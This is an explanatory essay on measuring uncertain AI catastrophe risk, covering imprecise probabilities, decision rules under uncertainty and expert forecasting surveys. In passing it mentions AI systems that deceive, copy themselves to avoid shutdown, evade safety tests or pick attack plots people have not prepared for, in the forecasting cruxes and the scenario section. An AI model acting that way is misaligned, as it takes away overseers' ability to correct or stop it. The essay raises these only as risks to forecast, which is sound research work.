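For a quantity such as the cost of a cyberattack, an analyst can draw a probability box, a pair of curves that must have the true cumulative distribution between them. A cumulative distribution gives the chance that the quantity is no greater than each possible value. Suppose the analyst knows only that an attack costs between nothing and $10 billion, and that the average is $1 billion. The chance of a loss of $5 billion or more can't exceed 20%, because a 20% chance of losing $5 billion already contributes $1 billion to the average. That chance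 could also be zero, if every attack costs exactly $1 billion. Repeating this calculation for every level of loss produces the two curves.

*Constructing Probability Boxes and Dempster-Shafer Structures* (Ferson, Kreinovich and colleagues, 2003) summarises ways to build probability boxes from data or theory. The assessor needs to supply only facts she can defend, such as a minimum, a maximum and an average. Kaplan and Garrick's family of risk curves requires much more, because she must state her level of confidence in each curve.

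Evidence theory, also called Dempster-Shafer theory, lets an assessor leave some of her belief uncommitted. Suppose a gas detector has an 80% chance of working and sounds at random if it is broken. The alarm sounds. The assessor assigns 80% to "there is a leak" and the other 20% to "there is a leak or there isn't", because a broken detector provides no information. Her *belief* in a leak is the total she has assigned to statements that imply a leak, which is 80%. Its *plausibility* is the total assigned to statements consistent with a leak, which is 100%. She has to judge how reliable each source is, but not how common leaks are.

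Combining sources is the difficult part. If a second, independent detector of the same kind also sounds, the leak is in doubt only if both are broken, so belief rises to 96%. When sources conflict, the usual rule discards the combinations that contradict each other and rescales the rest, which can go badly wrong. Suppose one doctor is 99% sure a patient has meningitis, another is 99% sure it is concussion, and each gives the remaining 1% to a brain tumour. The tumour is the only diagnosis that both allow, so the rule raises belief in it to 100%. Similar arithmetic gave the right answer in Neyman's example of the monster under the third bed because each expert really had ruled out a bed. It fails here because at least one doctor has ruled out a diagnosis by mistake. The Sandia National Laboratories report *Combination of Evidence in Dempster-Shafer Theory* (2002) surveys several alternative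 rules. For AI risk, where informed people give confident and incompatible answers, the choice of rule could affect the result more than the evidence does.

A credal set is a set of complete probability distributions that the assessor considers compatible with her evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares it to a committee in which each member has an exact opinion about everything. The set preserves dependencies between steps, which are lost when each step is given its own interval. In the two-world example, all six steps are certain in the dangerous world and each has a 20% chance in the safe one. If the assessor can say only that her credence in the dangerous world lies between 12.5% and 75%, each step has a probability between 30% and 80%, as in the chain above. But the chance that all six happen lies between 12.5% and 75%, since nearly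 all of it comes from the dangerous world. Multiplying the six separate intervals would give 0.07% to 26%.

But building a credal set takes a lot of judgment. The assessor has to decide which complete accounts of the world to include, with the links between steps in each. An account that nobody has thought of will be missing from the set, just as it would be from an event tree.

### Does sparse evidence call for a set?

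Some philosophers think that with sparse evidence even a perfectly rational person should have no exact credence. James Joyce, a leading defender of this view, distinguishes the balance of evidence, which is how far it favours one side, from its weight, which is how much of it there is. Suppose you have seen a coin land heads in about half of a hundred tosses, and know nothing about a second coin. A credence of 50% in heads seems reasonable for both, but you have much more evidence about the first. Joyce would use the single value 50% for the first coin and a set of values for the second. He calls such imprecise credences "the proper response to unspecific evidence" (quoted in Elga 2010, *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*).

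Elga, who disagrees, gives an example of such evidence. A stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste from a bag, then a live jellyfish, then a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. It is hard to see why anyone should be exactly 54% confident that the next object will be toothpaste.

Defenders of exact credences reply that a single number can be accompanied by information about how much new evidence would change it. If you start by treating every possible bias of the unfamiliar coin as equally likely, seeing one head raises your credence in another from 50% to 67%. After a hundred tosses with fifty heads, one more head raises it only to 50.5%. A credence that changes little with new evidence is called resilient. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that resilience gives no reason to prefer betting on the familiar coin, as many people do.

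Daniel Ellsberg's urn shows the same preference in a form that no exact credence can fit. The urn holds 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, which suggests they think red is more likely. But they would also rather bet on "blue or yellow" than on "red or yellow", which suggests they think blue is more likely. A defender of sets of probabilities can say that these people reasonably prefer known chances. Alternatively, they may suspect that whoever offers the bet has rigged the urn. That suspicion is sensible in ordinary life, and explaining it requires only exact credences.

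Elga argues that people with imprecise credences can't choose sensibly. Suppose someone's credence that it will rain tomorrow spans 10% to 80%. She knows in advance that she will be offered two bets, one right after the other.

| | It rains | It stays dry |
|---|---|---|
| Bet A | lose $10 | win $15 |
| Bet B | win $15 | lose $10 |
| Both bets | win $5 | win $5 |

Bet A is worth taking if the chance of rain is below 60%, and Bet B if it is above 40%, so anyone with an exact credence will want at least one of them. For the person with the range, Bet A has an expected value between −$5 and $12.50, and Bet B between −$7.50 and $10. It therefore seems reasonable for her to refuse either bet, but that would allow her to refuse both, even though taking both guarantees $5.

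A charitable foundation could make this mistake when funding research. Suppose one programme is valuable if AI systems are hard to align, another is valuable if they are easy to align, and running both is sure to be worth the cost. If the foundation considers each programme separately and finds the odds too unclear to act on, it may fund neither.

One way out is for the bettor to use the midpoint of her range, here 45%. Elga replies that if the evidence doesn't justify an exact credence, it doesn't justify an exact betting price either. A second is that refusing Bet A should narrow her range, so that she then accepts Bet B. But her decision about a bet isn't evidence about the weather. A third is for her to plan to accept Bet B after refusing Bet A. Elga answers that once Bet A is gone, Bet B offers the same payoffs as if Bet A had never existed, so someone who cares only about money has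 no new reason to take it.

Bradley and Steele argue in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?* (2014) that Elga's assumptions about rational choice are too strong and that someone with imprecise credences can make reasonable sequences of decisions. Jake Chandler shows that at least one version of the imprecise model, though not all, satisfies a slightly weaker form of Elga's principle. Another rule avoids the problem altogether, as Elga concedes in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (2012). Under this rule, a person chooses the option with the highest minimum expected value across the distributions in her set. If she looks ahead, she sees that accepting Bet A will lead her to accept Bet B and gain $5, while refusing Bet A will lead her to refuse Bet B too, so she accepts Bet A.

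The rule has a strange drawback of its own, since it can require her to pay to avoid information. Suppose someone takes a claim she knows nothing about, writes it on one side of a fair coin and its denial on the other, and puts whichever is true on the heads side. She can't tell which side is heads. Before looking at the result, she is exactly 50% confident of heads, and would accept a bet that wins $12 on heads and loses $10 on tails, because it is worth $1 on average. If she looks and sees the claim facing up, the coin has landed heads if the claim is true and tails if it is false. Her credence in the claim spans 0 to 100%, so her credence in heads now does too. Philosophers call this widening dilation, and it also happens if she sees the denial. Either way she would then refuse the bet, so she would pay almost $1 not to look.

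Very wide sets also make it impossible to learn. Suppose a test result is five times as likely if a claim is true as if it is false. A range of 10% to 80% then moves to 36% to 95%, but a range of 0 to 100% stays where it is, whatever the evidence. Ranges are also harder to grade. A scoring formula is strictly proper if it gives forecasters the best expected score only when they report exactly what they believe. Such formulas exist for exact probabilities, but *Scoring Imprecise Credences* (Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler, 2016) draws on a proof that none exists for imprecise ones. Someone who forecasts with a range therefore gives up a familiar form of accountability.

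Elga's argument does not count against publishing a range for a group, because he allows that the same evidence may permit many different credences, as long as each person has an exact one. Joyce's case does not support a range of 0 to 100% for AI catastrophe, since there is some evidence about it and new evidence could never change a range that wide. The dispute matters most to a person or government that has to act on a range, and for them it is about which decision rule to use.

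### Testing plans without agreeing on the odds

Seamus Bradley gives the example of flood defences, which engineers must design before anyone knows how often floods will come. Planners in this position often use scenarios. They begin with a decision, list the forces that could affect it, and pick out those that are both important and uncertain. For AI, these might be how fast systems improve and how hard they are to align. Combining fast or slow progress with easy or hard alignment gives four futures. They write a story for each future, consider how every policy would fare in it, and choose early signs that would show which future is arriving.

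Four stories cover few of the possible futures and may miss those in which a policy fails. Robust decision making, which Lempert, Popper and Bankes set out in their RAND study of long-term policy, uses a computer to search for such failures. Suppose a catastrophe costs 100 units. A government can do nothing, take a moderate measure that costs 1 unit and halves the risk, or take a strong measure that costs 8 units and cuts the risk by 90%.

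People who disagree about the odds first agree on a list of possible policies, a list of uncertainties, a model connecting the two and a standard for success. Here the standard might be an expected cost of no more than 10, and the uncertainties might include whether the moderate measure halves the risk or removes only a tenth of it. A computer then runs every policy through hundreds or thousands of combinations of assumptions. Although this resembles Monte Carlo simulation, the share of runs in which a policy fails is not a probability of failure, because the analysts chose the combinations to cover the possibilities, not to reflect how likely each one is.

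Next, the analysts look for what the failures have in common. If the moderate measure halves the risk, it meets the standard as long as the original risk is no higher than 18%. If it removes only a tenth of the risk, the limit is 10%. The plan is therefore vulnerable when the original risk is high and the measure barely works. The analysts revise the plan to address that weakness. For instance, they might start with the moderate measure and commit to the strong one if tests show that AI systems can evade the first. They then run the new plan through the same futures.

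The parties consider probabilities last, when they ask how likely the bad conditions would have to be to change the choice. If both measures work as claimed, the moderate one has the lower expected cost up to a risk of 17.5%. Carlsmith could double his estimate from 5% to 10% without changing the decision, so people don't need to agree on the exact number in this case.

The revised plan's weak point for AI is its reliance on warnings. It works only if the tests reveal a problem before the catastrophe, and Carlsmith and his critic Daniel disagreed about whether they would. The computer also searches only the futures that the model can represent.

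### One decision under several rules

Suppose the government considers three possible risks of catastrophe: 0.1%, 5% and 30%. The upper part of the table gives the expected cost of each policy, including the cost of the measure itself. The lower part gives each policy's regret, which is how much higher its expected cost is than that of the best policy for that level of risk.

| | Do nothing | Moderate | Strong |
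|---|---|---|---|
| Cost at 0.1% | 0.10 | 1.05 | 8.01 |
| Cost at 5% | 5.00 | 3.50 | 8.50 |
| Cost at 30% | 30.00 | 16.00 | 11.00 |
| **Largest cost** | **30.00** | **16.00** | **11.00** |
| Regret at 0.1% | 0 | 0.95 | 7.91 |
| Regret at 5% | 1.50 | 0 | 5.00 |
| Regret at 30% | 19.00 | 5.00 | 0 |
| **Largest regret** | **19.00** | **5.00** | **7.91** |

A government that wants to limit its worst-case loss takes the strong measure, because that measure's largest possible cost, 11, is lower than any other policy's. The same rule let the bettor avoid Elga's argument. A government that follows minimax regret takes the moderate measure, because its largest possible regret is lower than any other policy's.

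Both rules depend mostly on the ends of the probability range, even though they appear not to use probabilities. Every policy does worse as the risk rises, so the worst case is always at the top of the range, and the first rule ignores everything below it. Minimax regret uses both ends. In this example, the government could drop the 5% case without changing either rule's answer, even though 5% is Carlsmith's original estimate.

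| Range of risk considered | Smallest worst-case loss | Smallest maximum regret |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% to 3% | Moderate | Do nothing |
| 0.1% to 15% | Moderate | Moderate |
| 0.1% to 30% | Strong | Moderate |
| 0.1% to 40% | Strong | Strong |
| 6% to 30% | Strong | Strong |

The fourth range runs from the lowest to the highest figure Carlsmith gave for his own uncertainty. Under minimax regret, the choice switches from moderate to strong once the top of the range passes about 37%. It also switches if the bottom rises above 5% while the top stays at 30%. An official who wants a particular answer can therefore get it by arguing about which extreme values to take seriously, which is effectively an argument about probability.

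Other rules require a different judgement. Giving the three risks equal weight means using their average, 11.7%, which favours the moderate measure at an expected cost of 6.85. But the average depends on which three values someone happened to list. A compromise between the best and worst cases needs a weight for each, and because these costs rise linearly with the risk, choosing the weights is the same as choosing one probability. Equal weights give 15%, the same as the midpoint rule. Isaac Levi, another defender of credal sets, permits any policy that is best under at least one distribution in the set, subject to further conditions. That test excludes none of the three policies when the range is 0.1% to 30%, because each is best somewhere in it, but only the moderate measure passes when the range is 3% to 15%.

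Levi's test is the most transparent of these rules because it gives an answer only when the whole range supports it. The other rules always produce a choice, so a government that uses one should publish the range at which its choice would change.

### Separate scales for likelihood and confidence

An assessor also has to tell readers how firmly the evidence supports a number. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate science for governments, uses two scales. Its likelihood scale assigns words to probabilities, so that "very likely" means at least 90%, "likely" at least 66%, "about as likely as not" from 33% to 66%, "unlikely" at most 33%, and "very unlikely" at most 10%. Its confidence scale runs from very low to very high and has no numbers. Authors rate their confidence in a finding by judging how good the evidence is, how consistent it is, and how much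 experts agree.

The panel's 2021 report shows why the scales are separate. It found that doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere would very likely warm the planet by 2°C to 5°C in the long run. It assigned high confidence to the lower limit but only medium confidence to the upper one, a difference that the range alone would not have shown.

Wilson and colleagues report some consensus among risk researchers that assessors should accompany a probability with a judgement of whether the knowledge behind it is strong, moderate or weak. This judgement is separate from the quality of the assessment. A careful assessment with little data may rest on weak knowledge and can still be better than a careless one with plenty of data.

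On the IPCC's scales, Carlsmith's original estimate of 5% would be "very unlikely", with low confidence. That is more informative than the number alone, but the words are poorly suited to catastrophes. Most people would not call a one-in-twenty chance of human disempowerment "very unlikely" without qualification. His full range, from 0.1% to 40%, would run from "very unlikely" to "about as likely as not". The IPCC generally reserves its likelihood terms for findings with enough evidence to support a probability, so it might well assign none to AI catastrophe.

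### Pairing storytellers with underwriters

Bounds, boxes and decision rules all require a list of what might happen. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes an institution for lengthening that list, modelled on an exercise in which the American government asks insurers to estimate what they would have to pay after imaginary terrorist attacks. In one case, a car bomb scatters radioactive caesium over Atlanta, and the instructions specify the street corner, the amount of explosive and the wind direction.

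For AI, one team would write detailed stories of catastrophe, such as one in which a terrorist uses an AI system to design a nerve agent and releases it on the New York subway. A separate group of underwriters would estimate how often such an event might happen and how much damage it would do. The organisers would add the results to estimates based on real events and publish the story with the revised total. They would then repeat the process with a new story, so that each round accounts for one previously unimagined event.

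For a single scenario, the expected yearly loss is its frequency multiplied by its average damage. Suppose a team writes ten scenarios, each with a one-in-1,000 chance per year and damage of $50 billion. Each adds $50 million to the expected yearly loss, for a total of $500 million. An analyst who thought of only four would underestimate the loss by $300 million. The sum is correct only if the scenarios don't overlap.

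Carpenter and colleagues want to keep the writers of disaster scenarios separate from the underwriters, so that a frightening story does not automatically receive a high probability. This addresses a problem Tversky and Kahneman found in forecasters, who judged an event more likely when it was described in more detail. But the separation works only if the underwriters stay sceptical as the imagined disaster grows, which the model assumes but does not show. The model also assumes that the underwriters' errors about damage average out to zero, but shared errors would not.

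The terrorism exercise is a weaker precedent than it appears, because it mainly requires insurers to estimate losses, and they know what buildings and medical care cost. Estimating how often something unprecedented will happen is harder, and Carlsmith's reviewers disagreed widely about it. A detailed scenario adds to the difficulty, because an attack on a specific street corner at a specific hour has almost no chance of happening exactly as described. The underwriters must therefore decide how broad a class of similar attacks the scenario represents, and their choice could change the estimated frequency many times over.

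Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge several other limits. Their model treats each attack as independent of the last, but real attacks may come in clusters after someone discovers a new weakness. Hostile AI systems might also learn which plots people had prepared for and choose others, which is a reason to keep some of the stories secret. Finally, a team can always write a story in which the world ends. If a regulator assigned that story an infinite loss, it would outweigh every possible benefit of AI, however improbable it was, so Carpenter and colleagues warn against letting the worst story anyone can write dictate the strictest response.

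## How far apart are forecasts of AI catastrophe, and why?

Much of the survey evidence on AI catastrophe comes from the Forecasting Research Institute, whose researchers include Philip Tetlock. In 2022 it ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. According to Rose Hadshar, who co-wrote the institute's account of the AI results, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts took part in four stages of forecasting and argument from June to October. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, about eight times the median superforecaster's 0.38%.

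The organisers offered money for persuading others, but according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, few participants changed their minds, even among the most active. Some blamed the format. They had argued through written comments, in teams of about a dozen people with mostly anonymous usernames. One recalled often waiting more than a week for feedback and forgetting nearly everything about the question by the time it came.

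The institute now also runs a regular survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) described a panel of 339 experts, including highly cited AI scientists, economists, policy specialists and technical staff at the leading AI companies. In the ninth wave, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, the panel estimated the chance that AI would directly cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within a five-year period. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) also gives the panel's estimates assuming either slow AI progress up to 2030, which leaves AI as a capable assistant, or rapid progress, which produces systems that match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

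In September 2026 the institute put similar questions to four leading language models for its Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), which takes the median of their answers. All the figures below are medians.

| Forecasters and date | Event | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament AI experts, June–October 2022 | AI causes human extinction | | | 3% |
| Tournament superforecasters, June–October 2022 | AI causes human extinction | | | 0.38% |
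| LEAP experts, May–June 2026 | AI kills over 10% of people | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| LEAP experts, if progress is slow | AI kills over 10% of people | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| LEAP experts, if progress is rapid | AI kills over 10% of people | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| AIRO's four models, 10 September 2026 | AI kills at least 10% of people | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |

The rows for 2022 and 2026 do not show whether experts have become more worried, because extinction is a much narrower event than the death of a tenth of humanity.

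The LEAP experts' figures for 2050 and 2100 are five times as high under rapid progress as under slow progress (10% versus 2% for 2100), and their figure for 2030 is more than twelve times as high. Two people could therefore agree on how dangerous each scenario would be and still give different overall probabilities. If we ignore scenarios between these two, someone who puts 80% on rapid progress gets 80% × 10% + 20% × 2% = 8.4% by 2100, while someone who puts 20% on it gets 3.6%.

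LEAP's estimate of rapid progress is hard to use for this calculation. In an earlier wave, the average expert gave it 23%, but the experts were forecasting which scenario the panel would pick in 2030 as the one it was living in. After readers objected that this is not the same as the probability of rapid progress, the Forecasting Research Institute changed its wording.

Three of the four AI models gave probabilities for 2050 that were more than twice the human experts' 2%, and only Anthropic's Opus 5 was close to the experts. Each model searches the web, reads what it finds and submits its probabilities with a short explanation. *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports answers for 2050 from 1.5%, from Opus 5, to 7.5%, from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with a median of 6%. The median of four numbers is the average of the middle two, so since neither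 of those can be above 7.5%, neither can be below 4.5%.

The models' forecast for a catastrophe of this size from any cause by 2100 was also higher, at 19% compared with the experts' 10%. Subtracting the AI figures leaves 6.7% for the models and 5% for the experts, though this is only a rough guide because medians don't subtract exactly. The two sets of forecasts seem to differ mainly about AI, and much less about wars, pandemics and other dangers.

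### How the question moves the answer

LEAP's ninth wave shows how much forecasts depend on the definition of catastrophe. The median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050, but only a 2% chance of a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity by then. The same panel answered both questions in the same survey, so the 31-fold difference comes from the size of the event. For the smaller event, the median superforecaster gave 70% and the median member of the public gave 35%.

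A definition also explains much of the most alarming result of 2026. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 using the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and then answer again. The experts expected 18 of 24 types of AI risk to have at least a 10% chance of catastrophic results within five years if governments and companies add no new safeguards. The highest figure was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities such as deception or weapons design. LEAP's experts gave 0.3% for an AI catastrophe by 2030, about a seventieth of that.

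In LEAP, a catastrophe is roughly 800 million deaths or more. In the Delphi study, it is any one of more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale harm to something like democracy or privacy. The Delphi study also reports means, which a few very high answers can pull up, while LEAP reports medians.

The financial threshold is the easiest to reach. One of the panellists, quoted by the news site PPC Land, complained that if AI puts 200 graphic designers on $50,000 salaries out of work for a year, the damage already exceeds $1 million, even if everyone else benefits. By the same arithmetic, two million workers losing the same pay would reach the $100 billion threshold for a catastrophe, even if nobody died. Saeri and colleagues originally set that threshold at $10 billion, but raised it after a pilot test because some of the risks already cause more damage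 than that every year.

Press coverage left out much of this. The University of Queensland (2026), where several of the researchers work, gave all three thresholds in its announcement. International Business Times' *Scientists Were Asked About Top AI-Related Risks* (2026) summarised the finding as a 20% chance that AI does something catastrophic that harms humanity or kills a million people, and omitted the monetary threshold. Its headline also said that one in five scientists thought AI could develop dangerous capabilities. But the 21.5% figure is an average credence, not the share of scientists who held that view. The average could be the same whether every expert answered 21.5% or a few were nearly certain and the rest gave low figures.

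A reader also cannot combine the 18 risks into one total. If each had a 10% chance and they were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%. If they always occurred together, it would be 10%. Saeri and colleagues did not ask for the combined probability, and they warn that the outcomes are probably correlated. Some of the categories also overlap by design. For example, an AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon belongs under both weapons and dangerous capabilities.

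Estimates can also depend on whether people answer in percentages or odds. In a public survey connected with the 2022 tournament, people's estimates of extinction risk were about six orders of magnitude lower when they answered in odds, such as one in a million, than when they answered in percentages. Someone who thinks extinction is possible but extremely unlikely may write 1% when asked for a percentage and one in 100 million when asked for odds. An employee of the institute thought the effect would be weaker among experts, because most already had settled views, and among superforecasters, because they are used to probabilities. A reader replied that even an effect a thousand times weaker could greatly change the results. Nobody had tested the effect on the tournament's own participants.

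### Eight weeks of argument

People disagree even when they answer exactly the same question, which differences in definition cannot explain. In April and May 2023 the institute recruited 22 people to find out why. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues call the method adversarial collaboration, meaning that the two sides work together to identify what divides them. The sceptical group contained nine superforecasters and two experts. The concerned group contained eleven experts. The researchers found these eleven through Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and through the effective altruism movement, many of whose members worry about AI.

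The question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The researchers defined this more strictly than Carlsmith does, as either human extinction or a collapse in which, for a million years, the population stays below a million or the world economy stays below $1 trillion a year. A future in which machines rule over a few billion prosperous people would be an existential catastrophe under Carlsmith's definition but not under this one.

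The two groups spent eight weeks reading, writing and talking on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median concerned participant 31. The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned participants' median fell from 25% to 20%. The debate caused little of even this small change. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because politicians and the public had started paying more attention to AI risk after the release of the language model GPT-4.

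Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so ignorance of those arguments does not explain the gap. The groups also agreed about when AI would become powerful. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance, and the median concerned participant 88%, that by 2100 AI will outperform people at the mental side of more than 95% of economically important work. They disagreed about what would follow. The concerned group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the sceptics in 2450.

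Participants also searched for cruxes, meaning questions that would be settled by 2030 and would shift people's estimates for 2100. Finding a crux that would bring two people closer is harder than it sounds. Suppose a concerned participant puts the risk at 25% and a sceptic puts it at 1%, and the crux is whether safety testers find that an AI system can copy itself and avoid being shut down. If both think this has a 50% chance of happening, the result will leave them, on average, 24 points apart, just as they are now. Each person's current estimate is the average of what they would believe after a yes and after a no, so the average gap stays the same unless one answer would make the sceptic more worried than the concerned participant.

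A crux therefore works best when people disagree about how it will turn out. In the invented example below, the concerned participant gives the discovery an 80% chance and the sceptic gives it 20%.

| | Concerned participant | Sceptic | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 25% | 1% | 24 |
| Testers find the ability | 30% | 4% | 26 |
| Testers do not find it | 5% | 0.25% | 4.75 |

An onlooker who thinks the two results equally likely expects a gap of about 15 points, more than a third smaller. The best real crux, which resembled this example, was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find such abilities by 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that, for the median pair of opponents, the answer would narrow the gap from 22.7 points to 21.5, or by about 5%.

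Part of the difficulty was that the groups wanted to know different things. The concerned participants would learn most from progress in alignment research, and the sceptics from new lethal technologies or an AI system visibly seeking power in a harmful way. Many popular topics, such as the near-term economic effects of AI, would change neither group's views much. This fits the *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, which reports that participants in the 2022 tournament agreed much more about the near future of AI than about its dangers.

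Rosenberg and colleagues concluded that the disagreement went beyond AI. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and the concerned group from the observation that less intelligent species often die out when a more intelligent one arrives, as large mammals did on most continents after humans arrived. The concerned group was also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with many steps. The sceptics doubted that such arguments help forecast the future, so a better-constructed version of Carlsmith's chain might have changed their minds very little.

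The sceptics still took the risk seriously. One wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk." When the researchers asked about a wider set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including a halving of the population or widespread misery, the median sceptic gave 30% and the median concerned participant 40%. Much of their disagreement about the risk by 2100 is therefore about timing.

### What a spread between people measures

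The researchers picked these 22 people because they disagreed with each other, so the distance from 0.12% to 20% is not the uncertainty range for AI catastrophe. If the researchers had recruited only from the concerned group, the spread would have been much smaller, even though nobody would have known any more about AI.

The spread between people's forecasts also doesn't measure how unsure each person is. Ten people might all answer 5%, giving no spread, even if each thought, as Carlsmith did, that anything from 0.1% to 40% was defensible. Another ten might be evenly split between 0.1% and 20%, each sure of their figure.

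For quantities such as the share of working hours that AI will assist, LEAP measured both each forecaster's own uncertainty and the disagreement between forecasters. Suppose one forecaster thinks the share will be 10% or 20%, with equal chances, and another thinks it will be 20% or 30%, also with equal chances. Their averages are 15% and 25%. Statisticians measure variation by the variance, the average squared distance from the mean. Each forecaster's two values lie 5 points from that forecaster's average, so the variance within each person is 25. The two averages lie 5 points from the overall mean of 20%, so the variance between people is also 25. The variance of all four values is the sum, 50. In LEAP's actual forecasts, Murphy and colleagues attribute 49% of the variation to uncertainty within each person and 51% to disagreement between people, so a chart of the experts' best guesses would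 have left out about half of the variation.

Published intervals can also mislead. The Delphi study's 21.5% has a 95% confidence interval from 16.9% to 26.4%. This interval indicates how much the average might change with another sample of similar experts, not where the true risk probably lies. Asking four times as many experts would roughly halve the interval's width without making any of them surer about AI. When a reader of the tournament's results wondered why the intervals for extinction were so narrow, another likewise explained that they describe what the median person would say, not how uncertain each forecaster is.

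A survey's results can depend as much on who answers as on what they know. Suppose a field has 1,000 experts, of whom 100 put the risk of catastrophe at 20% and 900 put it at 1%. The mean is 2.9% and the median is 1%. If half of the more worried group but only a tenth of the others reply to a survey, the sample contains 50 worried experts and 90 others, so the mean rises to 7.8% while the median stays at 1%. If only a twentieth of the others reply, the median jumps to 20%, because the 50 worried experts now outnumber the 45 others.

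Selection may have affected the experts' forecasts in the 2022 tournament. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. One reader suggested that experts who volunteer to argue for months about the end of the world are probably more open than usual to strange ideas, and therefore to arguments for AI risk. The reader proposed academics from unrelated fields as a comparison group. The Delphi study has a similar weakness, because its experts rated only the risks in which they specialised, and people often choose a specialty because it worries them.

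Still, selection does not show which group is right. Some people may have joined effective altruism because they had examined the case for AI risk and found it convincing. Superforecasters were also selected, for their accuracy on questions that mostly resolved within two years, and such questions may favour people who expect the world to stay much as it is.

Tournament participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for nuclear weapons and engineered diseases. Someone's general sense of how fragile the world is probably affects all three answers, which would mean that forecasts of AI risk differ partly because forecasters differ in temperament. Those who gave high estimates may also have noticed a weakness that would make every disaster worse, such as poor cooperation between governments.

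### When forecasters agree

A study of biological risk gives a reason to be cautious about trusting forecasts because they agree. In *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 strong generalist forecasters for the chance that people would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 in 2028. The median expert gave 0.3%, or 1.5% assuming that AI could match a top team of virologists at solving problems in laboratory experiments. The generalists gave similar answers.

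Despite their very different backgrounds, both groups also expected the dangerous abilities to arrive around 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that OpenAI's o3 model had already matched the virologists by April 2025, about five years earlier than both groups expected.

That mistake affects the 0.3% as well. If the risk with the ability is 1.5%, an overall estimate of 0.3% implies at most a 20% chance that AI will have it, because 20% × 1.5% is 0.3%. Anyone who held both figures should have raised their overall estimate fivefold, to 1.5%, on hearing about o3. The medians may come from different people, so this may not describe any one expert. Safeguards could undo most of a rise like this. In a related scenario where AI enables half of all non-experts to make influenza virus, the median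 expert put the risk at 1.25%, or 0.4% if AI companies prevented users from getting round their models' restrictions and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders.

Agreement among forecasters is weaker evidence when they share sources. The Delphi experts read one another's answers between rounds, which can correct misunderstandings but also spread a persuasive mistake. AIRO's models learned from much of the same text and search the same web, where they can find LEAP's forecasts, so three models' estimates near 6% are not independent. In the adversarial collaboration, one of the facts that would most change each group's estimates was whether their own peers had changed their minds by 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is mostly because people would take such a change as a sign of surprising news. If several of those peers were also watching one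 another, a whole group could come to agree because of very little evidence.

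## Does a wide range make a single probability uninformative?

Carlsmith's best estimate was 5%, but his range ran from 0.1% to 40%. Many people conclude that such an uncertain number is uninformative. They may mean that it would not change any decision, that hardly any evidence supports it, that it would change as soon as someone learned something new, or that nobody could justify it to the people who would bear the burden of a policy based on it. One of these complaints can be true of a number when the others are not. For example, a doctor may have excellent evidence for a probability that makes no difference to the treatment, and a commander who has to act tonight may have to base the decision on a guess.

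### Guesses and public policy

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) make the fullest case against using these numbers. They argue that a probability has no authority of its own. If they announced an 80% chance that aliens would land within ten years, readers would ask for evidence. They don't object to researchers or companies making such forecasts, only to governments relying on them. They say a government that limits people's freedom must explain why, and that in a liberal democracy it should not act on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. For example, restricting the open release of AI models would burden everyone who benefits from open models.

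Narayanan and Kapoor consider three ways in which a forecaster might persuade a sceptic. One is induction from a reference class, the set of past cases treated as similar enough to supply a base rate. An insurer can do this for car accidents, where the choice of which drivers to count might change the answer by 20%. The choice is harder in politics, where an analyst forecasting whether Greece would leave the euro could look at failed negotiations, withdrawals from treaties or forced changes of currency. For AI, people have tried the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these shows whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. They acknowledge that the problem is a matter of degree, since no reference class is ever clearly correct. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) likewise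 mention the view that every event is unique in some way, and that it all depends on how one defines the class.

Another way to estimate a probability is to deduce it from a theory. This works for asteroids because scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate from them to the frequency of large ones. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how big an impact would darken the sky long enough to ruin the world's harvests. The nearest equivalent for AI compares the computing power of machines with that of the brain. Narayanan and Kapoor find the assumptions behind this comparison far shakier than those used for asteroids, and the comparison has no bearing on loss of control.

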